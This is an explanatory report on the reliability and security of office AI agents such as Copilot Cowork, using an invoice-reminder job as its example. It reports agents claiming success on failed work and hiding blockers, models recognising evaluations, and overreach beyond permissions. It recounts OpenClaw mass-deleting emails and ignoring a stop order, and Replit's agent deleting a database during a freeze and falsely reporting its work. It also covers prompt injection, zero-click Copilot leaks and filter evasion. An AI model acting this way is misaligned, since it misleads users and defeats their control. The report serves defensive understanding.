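Horvitz's rule also applies to Cowork's "Don't ask again" option. Suppose the clerk has approved the first of forty reminders, and the agent is right 97% of the time. Answering the prompts for the other thirty-nine would take 19.5 minutes. An attentive clerk would prevent about 140 minutes of repairs, and the clerk who catches 30% of errors would prevent about 42. On these figures, both would save time by keeping the prompts.

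Perversely, though, the rule sets a lower threshold for the agent to stop asking the careless clerk, 0.986 instead of 0.996, because asking that clerk achieves less. This supports more autonomy only for agents that are already very accurate. Below about 0.95, the clerk's carelessness is a reason not to use the agent for the job.

### Can an agent estimate its own accuracy?

The rule works only if the estimate of p is reliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to judge solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks, each produced by an agent using the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to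 15 percentage points.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and a payment reminder is far easier than a large programming task. The study is still useful because it shows that predictions can be accurate on average without reliably identifying which solutions are good. A simple statistical correction brought GPT's average prediction close to its true success rate, but its predictions were still only slightly better than chance at telling good solutions from bad ones. If an agent reports a 35% chance of success for every task, the user can't tell which ones to check, even if that rate is accurate.

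Searching for more information may not help. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident because the results were noisy. An agent that searches a cluttered mailbox for proof of payment might have the same problem. Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for stating confidence that matched the eventual result. They became better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but mostly no better at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. The tests used text-based simulations, which are very different from office work.

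The invoice job also requires unusual precision. To be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 240 reminders, a firm would need to see it send about 720 in a row without an error. At forty reminders a month, that would take eighteen months, and the vendor might well change the model before then.

### Whose costs count

Horvitz defines the value of an action as its value "for the user", so the 120 minutes in the example include only the clerk's time, not the customer's. If a wrong reminder also takes up 120 minutes of the customer's time, the agent should send reminders without asking an attentive clerk only if fewer than one in 480 is wrong. Some harms, such as disclosing a customer's bank details, are also hard to express in minutes.

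In Pochampally's matched scenarios, making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points. Making its result visible to other people had almost no effect on that rate for most models. Each finding rests on only three families of invented situations, so the exact figures may not apply to real offices.

The time lost to a prompt differs between users too. Half a minute is plausible for a clerk at a desk, but a prompt that interrupts a difficult phone call could easily take up five. In that case asking can't save time overall, because a correct reminder only saves five minutes. LookOut let users set the values or the two thresholds themselves. Few clerks could choose sensibly between 0.986 and 0.996, though most could name the customers nobody should email without checking.

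When one person runs several agents, each question delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that could search for a missing fact, ask a person they all shared, or continue with other work. They showed that an agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide whether it should ask. An agent with other work may benefit from asking early, since it can continue while it waits. Their method for coordinating the questions reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules, in 864 artificial cases.

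An agent might be right about 99.9% of ordinary payment emails and still be wrong every time about one carefully forged notice of new bank details. An attacker writes the evidence the agent uses to estimate p, and can keep trying until the agent is confident and wrong. Microsoft acknowledges this risk when it warns that hidden instructions may deceive Copilot. A high confidence score is therefore a poor reason to skip approval for payments or changes to bank details, whatever the agent's average accuracy.

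### Teaching agents when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Horvitz's approach to language models. The model lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its final decision. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort in answering.

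Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually adjusted alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed confidence cut-off sometimes did about as well, but it needed adjusting for every task and every penalty for asking. The new method also had failures, including one test with a very high penalty for asking, where it would have done better never to ask.

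When an agent should ask depends on what information is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different stages. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never received the missing information had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it 70% of the way through did not help. Details about which data to use remained useful for longer, until about halfway through.

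*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason for such patterns: an irreversible step removes options, so handing a decision to someone else is most valuable before the agent takes that step. If the clerk counts "overdue" from the due date, but the agent counts from the invoice date and asks only after sending twenty emails, it will already have emailed some customers whose payments aren't overdue.

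When Gulati and colleagues left it to the models whether to ask a question, GPT-5.2 asked one in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a small model questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. When the prompt let it choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. They then trained it with rewards for useful clarifying questions and penalties for asking unnecessarily or failing to ask. After training, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions, but still asked needlessly on 26% of the clear ones.

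Better prompts can help larger models decide when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report their confidence in the next step separately from their doubts about the request. An agent that is unsure which of two similar invoices matches a payment may need to look more closely, but it should ask if it doesn't know whether the clerk wants to include a disputed invoice. On simulated household tasks, separate reports scored 73% higher than a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when necessary and staying quiet otherwise.

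Much of this research assumes that users know the right answer, a weakness that matters for non-technical staff. Li and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues simulated users who had the correct information, and Wang and colleagues assumed that human answers were right. The invoice example shows that a lot can depend on this assumption.

The wording of a question also matters. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that an agent name the missing details, ask only for what it needs and restate what it will do next. Pochampally tested how agents responded to a plain "yes" after asking a question. The agents went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing. A user can answer "May I send this?" by clicking a "Send" button, but that click doesn't answer "Should I send this today or on Friday?"

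Pochampally also found that all ten models chose to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging someone else's proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it performed. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a vendor that tests only a model's judgment could greatly overestimate how often its agent will ask the clerk.

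## Mistakes agents make without any attacker

An agent that acts without asking can get an honest request wrong even if nobody has tampered with the emails and files it reads. When Microsoft evaluated Cowork, it checked for faults such as wrong recipients, unsupported claims, skipped steps and partly finished tasks. Cowork's application card describes these evaluations but gives no scores, so the best evidence on how often such faults occur comes from tests of other agents.

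### How an honest request goes wrong

An agent may misread an instruction. A clerk who types "email each customer a reminder" means one email per customer. If the agent sends one per invoice, a customer with six overdue invoices gets six accurate but annoying emails. For the preview version of Cowork, Microsoft recommended clear, specific instructions with details about recipients, formatting and expected outcomes, which helps with the ambiguities a clerk can foresee.

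An agent can also understand the request but apply it to the wrong record. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, tests for this mistake in AutomationBench. A sample task from its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* requires the agent to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won in a customer database that also contains Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. In the invoice job, an agent making the same mistake could send Harlow Ltd's account statement to Harlow Services Ltd.

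False facts are harder to spot. The agent has to report the €120,000 Meridian deal in dollars, using a spreadsheet that lists an old exchange rate and a new one. The new rate gives $156,000 and the old one $132,000, and an email with the wrong figure looks as convincing as one with the right figure. A payment reminder could also quote last month's balance, or a late fee that isn't in the customer's contract. Microsoft advertises completed results from Cowork, but tells users to treat the emails and documents it writes as drafts.

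Sometimes an agent does more than the clerk wanted. When sending a reminder to a customer who is ninety days late, for example, it might also put the account on hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a big improvement, but the test is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of overreach.

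Reports on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, conflict. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it often misjudges what users want and that "mission creep" is common. He also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave the model 37.6% on the alignment part of its own benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks.

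The agent may also do only part of a task and report success. Suppose six of the forty customers have no email address on file. The agent sends thirty-four reminders and reports, "I've sent the overdue reminders". Zapier says one of the common failures in its test was processing only some items on a list and then summarising the work as if it were complete.

An agent can repeat any of these mistakes. If it puts an old bank account number in its template, all forty customers receive the wrong number within minutes.

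### How small errors add up

If every step of a job has the same chance of being right, and the steps don't affect each other, the chance that the whole job is right is:

chance of a perfect job = (reliability per step) ^ (number of steps)

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes twenty steps without an error about 67% of the time. At 99%, that rises to about 82%. The invoice job has 160 steps if each of the forty reminders takes four (finding the contact, writing the email, sending it and updating the ledger).

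| Reliability per step | All 20 steps right | All 160 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 4% |
| 99% | 82% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 85% |

These figures can be too pessimistic because agents check their results and fix some of their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of steps but corrects half of them in time is effectively 99% reliable per step. However, an agent can correct a draft but not an email that a customer has already read. It can also miss its own mistakes. If it has misunderstood what "overdue" means, for example, it will check its work against the same misunderstanding.

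The figures also depend on errors being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose 2% of reminders are wrong on average. If the errors are scattered at random, the clerk has a 45% chance of a perfect batch of forty, and the average batch contains 0.8 wrong emails. If the errors all come from a single misreading that spoils every email in one batch out of fifty, the average is still 0.8 per batch, but forty-nine batches are perfect and every customer in the fiftieth gets a wrong email. Assuming independence in that case would understate the chance of a perfect month and greatly understate how bad the worst month can be.

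The two patterns call for different checks. Someone who knows the right bank account number will spot a wrong one in the template by reading any five of the forty reminders. But if only one reminder is bad, there is only a one-in-eight chance that those five include it.

The formula is also too optimistic if reliability falls as a job gets longer. Microsoft warns that Cowork's performance might degrade on very complex tasks with many interdependencies. A firm that uses an agent's error rate on short jobs to predict its reliability on long ones may therefore overestimate it.

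### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent usually tries it on a job or two. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a trial reveals about an agent's reliability. They built 507 tasks in five simulated businesses, including an online shop, a hotel and travel company and a car insurer, and ran 18 models twenty times on each task. In a typical task, the agent must change a booking or give an employee access to an application, following a written policy that can exceed 3,000 words. A simulated customer or employee makes the request but reveals some of the facts only if the agent asks for them. A program then checks the company's records, and the agent passes only if it made every required change and no others.

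Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate on a single attempt, 66.5%, but it passed only 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, passed 57.4% of the time on a single attempt and passed 17.6% of the tasks on all twenty. The small model Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its result varied between runs on nearly four-fifths of the tasks.

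Opus 5's reliability also varied widely between tasks. It succeeded all twenty times on nearly half of them and averaged about 36% on the rest. If every task had been equally hard, with a 66.5% chance of success each time, it would have completed almost none of them twenty times in a row. An overall score can therefore mislead a firm in either direction, because the agent may be more or less reliable on the job the firm cares about than the score suggests.

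The clerk can learn something from a single successful trial, but how much depends on the model. On these figures, if Opus 5 completes a randomly chosen task once, there is a 71% chance that the task is one it completed on every attempt. The chance is 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. The clerk should therefore repeat the trial several times, preferably on copies of real invoices, including awkward ones.

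Retrying until something works is a common way to get good results from a model, and it does little harm when the task is a draft or a formula. It is a poor method for the invoice job because each failed attempt may already have sent emails. Li and colleagues found that in many failed runs, the agent made technically valid changes to the records and finished without a crash or error message.

### Tests of office work

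Agents did poorly in early tests in simulated workplaces. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Xu, Song and colleagues, tested them in an imitation software firm with 175 tasks, shared files and simulated colleagues on a chat program. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), by Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, tested agents on sales and customer service work. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask for details.

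Scores on some newer tests have risen quickly. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported in April that even the best models completed less than 10% of its tasks. By December, the best scores on Zapier's leaderboard were 68% in both marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in support and 43% in human resources. Each score is the best by any model in that field, and no single agent achieved them all. Zapier may also have changed the test between versions.

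The test is deliberately hard. Each task gives the agent a small simulated company with 47 possible applications, outdated rows and policies buried in the inbox. In the Meridian task, the agent must work out from an email which team should hear about the deal. It must also discover that the customer's parent company has an unresolved critical complaint, which means the support team needs a copy. The agent fails if it emails a team that shouldn't receive the notice. It can't ask questions or seek approval. An assistant such as Cowork can do both, so it should avoid some of these failures if the employee answers well.

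Progress is much slower on a test developed by the software company ServiceNow. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes 1,117 tasks in simulated business systems. In one sample, the agent must create a copy-protected folder for an external audit, fill it with four documents, share it with two auditors until a set date, mark two IT incidents as resolved but not closed, and delete an old report. Claude Fable 5 led in July, completing 51% of tasks. It still led Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* leaderboard in December with 51.1%, although the list by then included GPT-6.2 Astra.

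Agents succeeded on 58% of email tasks and 53% of tasks involving files in Drive, but on 28% of IT service tasks and 26% of human resources tasks, where they must follow more detailed policies. The invoice job involves both kinds of work. Sending the email is easy, but deciding who should receive it depends on payment terms, disputes and promises made to individual customers.

In the July results, Fable 5 passed 79% of individual checks but only 51% of whole tasks, because a task fails if any of its checks fails. If every task had five checks, as the audit example does, and failures were independent, only 31% of tasks would pass. The actual rate of 51% suggests that failures cluster in certain tasks, much as they did for Opus 5.

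An agent fails a task whether it puts an extra file in the audit folder or shares the folder with a stranger, so a low pass rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on 28 tasks in older business software, records both whether the agent finished the job and whether it left the system in an acceptable state. An agent that stops and leaves the ledger untouched has failed safely, which may be better than reporting success and leaving wrong entries behind. Office buyers need to know what state an agent leaves the system in, and most leaderboards don't report it.

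Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and running small experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

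While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their limit on text length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. An office agent preparing a report on late payers could make a similar mistake by treating a failed search for payments as proof that nobody had paid.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Research work is more open-ended than chasing invoices, so the same models would not necessarily fail at the clerk's job. But the result shows that a high score on general tests is not enough to predict whether an employer would accept a model's work.

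Well-defined tests may make agents look better than they would in an office. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three tests of paid digital work. It expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness in practice, but found the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do the whole job. One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, measures how often an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the test began. Many of the projects involve architecture, video or 3D design, so for an accounts department the trend is more relevant than the score.

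None of these scores measures Copilot Cowork itself. Microsoft's application card lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 among Cowork's models, and both are older than the leaders on these tests. Cowork's approval prompts, connectors and instructions could also make it more or less reliable than the same models in a laboratory. Microsoft has measured whether Cowork uses the correct recipients, dates and file names, and publishing those results would answer the clerk's question more directly than any leaderboard.

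### When the agent doesn't mention the problem

Many mistakes would do little harm if the agent reported them. A clerk can easily look up six missing email addresses, but only if the agent's final message says they are missing. In one analysis of failed tasks, Zapier found that the agent had reported success in 72% of failures by a Claude Opus model, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by a Gemini model.

Those models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. If an agent completes 65 out of 100 finance jobs, the best current result on Zapier's test, and reports success on 84% of its failures, it would report 94 successes, 29 of them false, and only six failures. Nearly a third of its success reports would be wrong, so the clerk would have little reason to skip checking.

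Newer models have not reliably fixed this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

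These results are compatible because they measure different things. An agent may correctly avoid guessing the contents of a missing price list, then deliver a quotation without saying that it never found the list. It has taken no improper action, but the employee may send the quotation believing the prices are current. For someone who relies on the agent's summary, the omission could matter more than the improvement.

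OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The problem therefore depends partly on the software around the model, and a company that uses the same model in another product would need to add and test its own instructions. A clerk can try something similar by asking the agent to list each customer it skipped and why. Comparing the number of emails in the Sent folder with the number of overdue customers is safer still, because that check doesn't depend on the agent's report.

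Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the stable scores on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. He argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so similar scores from one version to the next may mean that safety is declining. The data don't establish this, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way at work. But the possibility is a good reason for firms to check their own agents' reports on ordinary jobs.

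### An inbox and a database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to help with her overflowing inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a computer in her home. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she confirmed. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, and she wrote on X that she had to run to the computer to halt it.

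In a message afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without Yue's approval. Mail programs usually let people restore such messages for several weeks, so she probably lost little permanently. Yue thought the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The summary had apparently left out her instruction to wait.

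Some of this risk applies to office products too. Microsoft says that Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, its two main stores for company documents, and that users can pause or cancel a task at any time. Cowork's approval prompts are also built into the product, whereas Yue's safeguard was a sentence in a conversation. But office workers give agents many instructions that exist only in the conversation. If the clerk types "leave the disputed invoices alone" at the start of a long job, no product control enforces it, and an agent could lose that instruction in the same way. Cowork can also edit files and help organise an inbox, so the ban on deleting files doesn't rule out every kind of loss.

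Yue's earlier trial also shows that an agent that succeeds once may not succeed every time. The inbox in that trial was too small to trigger the failure, so no number of successful runs would have revealed it.

In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an application for over a week by describing what he wanted to the agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. He complained that it had also filled the application with invented people and given him false reports about its work.

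The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. It would also offer a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

This case is further from office work because Replit's agent wrote and ran code against a database it fully controlled, while an office agent usually reaches a business system through a connector that offers a limited set of actions. The nearest office equivalent is an agent with permission to change many ledger entries at once. But Lemkin was in much the same position as the clerk, because he was directing technical work in ordinary language and depended on the agent to explain what had happened. Someone who believed the agent's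 message about the lost data might have spent days re-entering records. After a serious mistake, the clerk should ask the administrator or the vendor what can be restored, rather than rely on the agent's answer.

Both incidents became famous because the people affected described them to large audiences. They show what can happen, but not how often it does.

### How often people make the same mistakes

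People also send emails to the wrong customer and copy old figures into spreadsheets. For years, misdirected email has been among the most common data breaches that organisations report to Britain's privacy regulator. Ray Panko's review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998) found mistakes in most of the spreadsheets that auditors had examined closely. It also described experiments in which people typically got a few percent of cells wrong. Over a long job, small errors add up for people as they do for agents.

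Mistakes alone are not a good reason to reject an agent. If a clerk and an agent each get 2% of reminders wrong, and the mistakes are equally serious, the agent does no more harm on average and saves several hours of work. Agents may do better on dull tasks, such as comparing hundreds of invoice numbers, where people's attention wanders.

Direct comparisons are scarce, though. A spreadsheet audit and a test full of planted traps measure different work, and a new employee might also choose the wrong Meridian. The clerk also has some protections that an error rate leaves out. Writing forty emails by hand takes an afternoon, so the first angry reply may arrive before the clerk has sent the rest, while an agent with the same error rate can finish the batch before anyone can object. The clerk may also remember that a customer phoned about a dispute, and will usually know which six reminders remain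 unsent.

Epoch's comparison is useful because it applies the same standard to models and employees, and the results don't always favour the employees. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. That success rate is good enough for charts because Epoch can discard a bad chart before publication, but it would be far too low for emails sent outside the organisation without a check.

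## Hidden instructions in emails and documents

A firm can estimate how often its agent makes accidental mistakes, such as emailing the wrong recipient. That estimate is a poor guide to the risk of attack, because an attacker looks for cases where the agent fails and can keep changing a message until it works. Such attacks often use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, file or web page.

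### One stream of text

The model receives the vendor's instructions, the clerk's request and any emails the agent retrieves as one long text. Labels may mark where each part begins, but they are also text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model may follow it even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

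The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after an older attack, SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into a text box on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists for language models, which don't separate commands from other text.

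Office work makes the problem harder because legitimate emails often contain requests. If a customer writes, "Please send a copy of the March invoice to our new bookkeeper", the clerk may well want the agent to do it. An agent that ignored every request in an email would be safer but much less useful. A useful agent has to judge who is asking and what that person is entitled to, even though a stranger can lie about both.

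Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority tricks it into misusing the authority it has. An outsider can't open the firm's payroll file, but might trick an agent with a clerk's permissions into opening it. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage, since they can't count on a fix.

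### Private data, text from strangers and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's message, follow an instruction in it to collect confidential files, and send them to the stranger. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

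Email alone can provide all three. The clerk's mailbox holds private correspondence, anyone who knows the address can send text to it, and the agent can send messages from it. Blocking email would not be enough, because a tool can also send data out when it contacts a website, as Willison notes.

He was especially worried about people who combine tools from different suppliers. A vendor can test its own product but not every combination of connectors customers might choose. A clerk who connects a harmless-looking application to an agent may supply the missing property without realising it.

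Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. It says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent's actions must be approved by a person or validated by another reliable check.

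Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which matters in an accounts department. If an attacker gets an agent to replace a supplier's bank details in the ledger, no data has to leave the firm, because the firm will send the money itself when it next pays the supplier.

The table applies Meta's three options to the invoice job.

| What the firm removes | How the agent would work | What the clerk loses |
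|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | It uses the ledger and messages from colleagues | It can't see a customer's email saying that the invoice is paid |
| Private data | It reads incoming email but can't open the ledger or the rest of the mailbox | It can't tell who owes money |
| Freedom to send and change things | It prepares reminders, then sends them only to trusted addresses or after a person has checked them | Time spent on checking |

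The first option is harder to achieve than it looks, because a ledger may contain text that outsiders wrote, such as payment references. The second makes the job impossible. The third is close to an ordinary Cowork session, in which the agent asks before it sends an email. But if the clerk ticks "Don't ask again" for emails, the agent may have all three properties without supervision for the rest of the conversation.

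An agent can also switch between these arrangements during a job. For example, it might research a customer on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the firm's own records. Meta warns that following the rule doesn't prevent every harm. A hidden instruction could still lead the agent to put false information in a summary, and a user might approve a dangerous action without thinking.

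### EchoLeak and ReLeak

Researchers have repeatedly found such weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The first to become widely known was EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim reported to Microsoft in January 2025. It could have exposed chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. "Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open or click on anything. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations vulnerable. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

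On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that could have leaked confidential information from work emails, chats and files. Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team had found EchoLeak before the network security company Cato bought Aim.

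Cato says it knows of no real attack that used the ReLeak flaws, but victims of a silent leak may not notice anything to report. Cato also sells AI security products, so it gains from publicity about such flaws. The flaws were real, though, since Microsoft fixed all three and rated one critical.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so two of them stayed open for at least 83 days after Microsoft learned of them. Customers could not install a fix themselves because the faults were on Microsoft's servers. This also helped small firms, which received the repairs without having to do anything.

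According to Faisal, Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks, and the researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Some of the functions Copilot had gained over time created new ways for data to leak. Adding functions to an assistant that reads outside email carries this risk even when each function is useful and seems harmless.

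None of the three attacks required the employee to approve an outgoing message, so asking before every email, as Cowork does, would not have stopped them. An attacker who gained control of Cowork might also do more than leak data, because it can send messages and reschedule meetings. Its approval prompts would give the user a chance to stop some of those actions.

### Why staff training helps little

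Security training teaches employees to distrust unexpected emails, check the sender and avoid suspicious links. This helps when an attack depends on the employee doing something unwise. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that in these attacks, the email could sit unread in the inbox until the employee made a legitimate request and Copilot retrieved the email while answering it.

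The clerk might ask the agent, "What have customers said this week about their unpaid invoices?" Training can't sensibly forbid that question, because the product is meant to answer it. Leaving a suspicious email unopened doesn't protect the clerk, because the agent may read it anyway. Opening the email may not reveal the instruction, which can be invisible on the screen.

Training is more useful against attacks that need a click. SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have exposed emails and authentication codes through specially crafted web links, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Avoiding unfamiliar links might have protected some employees.

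Staff can also learn not to connect new applications to an agent without asking, and to stop a task if the agent opens something unexpected. A clerk who sees an agent open a payroll folder while it is chasing invoices should cancel the task and tell someone. But this works only if the display shows which folder the agent has opened, and the agent may already have sent the data elsewhere by then.

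### Training models and filtering what they read

If employees can't spot the attack, the software has to resist it. Developers train models to prioritize their users' instructions over anything in an email that looks like an instruction. Staff don't have to work differently, and the model becomes less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but it still might. The same model can respond differently to the same message on different occasions, and attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

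Vendors may also label outside text to help the model tell it apart from instructions. According to David C, Microsoft's researchers found that such labels make attacks harder, and even simple tags around an email can help. However, the model learned to follow labels through the same imperfect training as everything else, so it may not always do so.

Classifiers, separate programs that scan text for signs of an attack, can stop some messages before the model reads them. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same idea. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

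Simple arithmetic supports him. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, and an attacker sends twenty differently worded emails whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%

A filter is worth having even if it misses some emails with hidden instructions, because the model might still ignore those instructions. But filters also block legitimate emails. If a department received 300 of these a day and its filter blocked 1% of them, the agent would miss three. If one were a customer's proof of payment, the agent would then send that customer a reminder to pay.

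### Attack success rates in 2026

In system cards, the reports that accompany new models, developers have begun to publish figures on how often these attacks work. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, separates the results by setting and by number of attempts. The settings included a restricted programming environment and one in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Digital Applied (2026) took figures for two later models from the card that Anthropic published in June. Those figures come from a programming test in which the attacker adapts to the model's defences.

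| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming, without extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Programming, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
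| Claude Fable 5 | Programming, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Opus 4.6's results varied greatly between settings, so a firm can't use a model's programming results to predict how it will behave in a web browser or an inbox. Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. The extra safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more often than not.

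Some situations also seem to be much easier to attack than others. If every attempt on the screen test had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate was still below 80% after 200. Attacks must therefore have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, and a firm has no easy way to know which kind its own work resembles.

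The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% figure depends on how the testers counted successful attacks. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model resisted every attempt in nearly all scenarios. If it is the success rate of each attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The zero for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it was more secure than the later models, whose test may have used stronger attacks.

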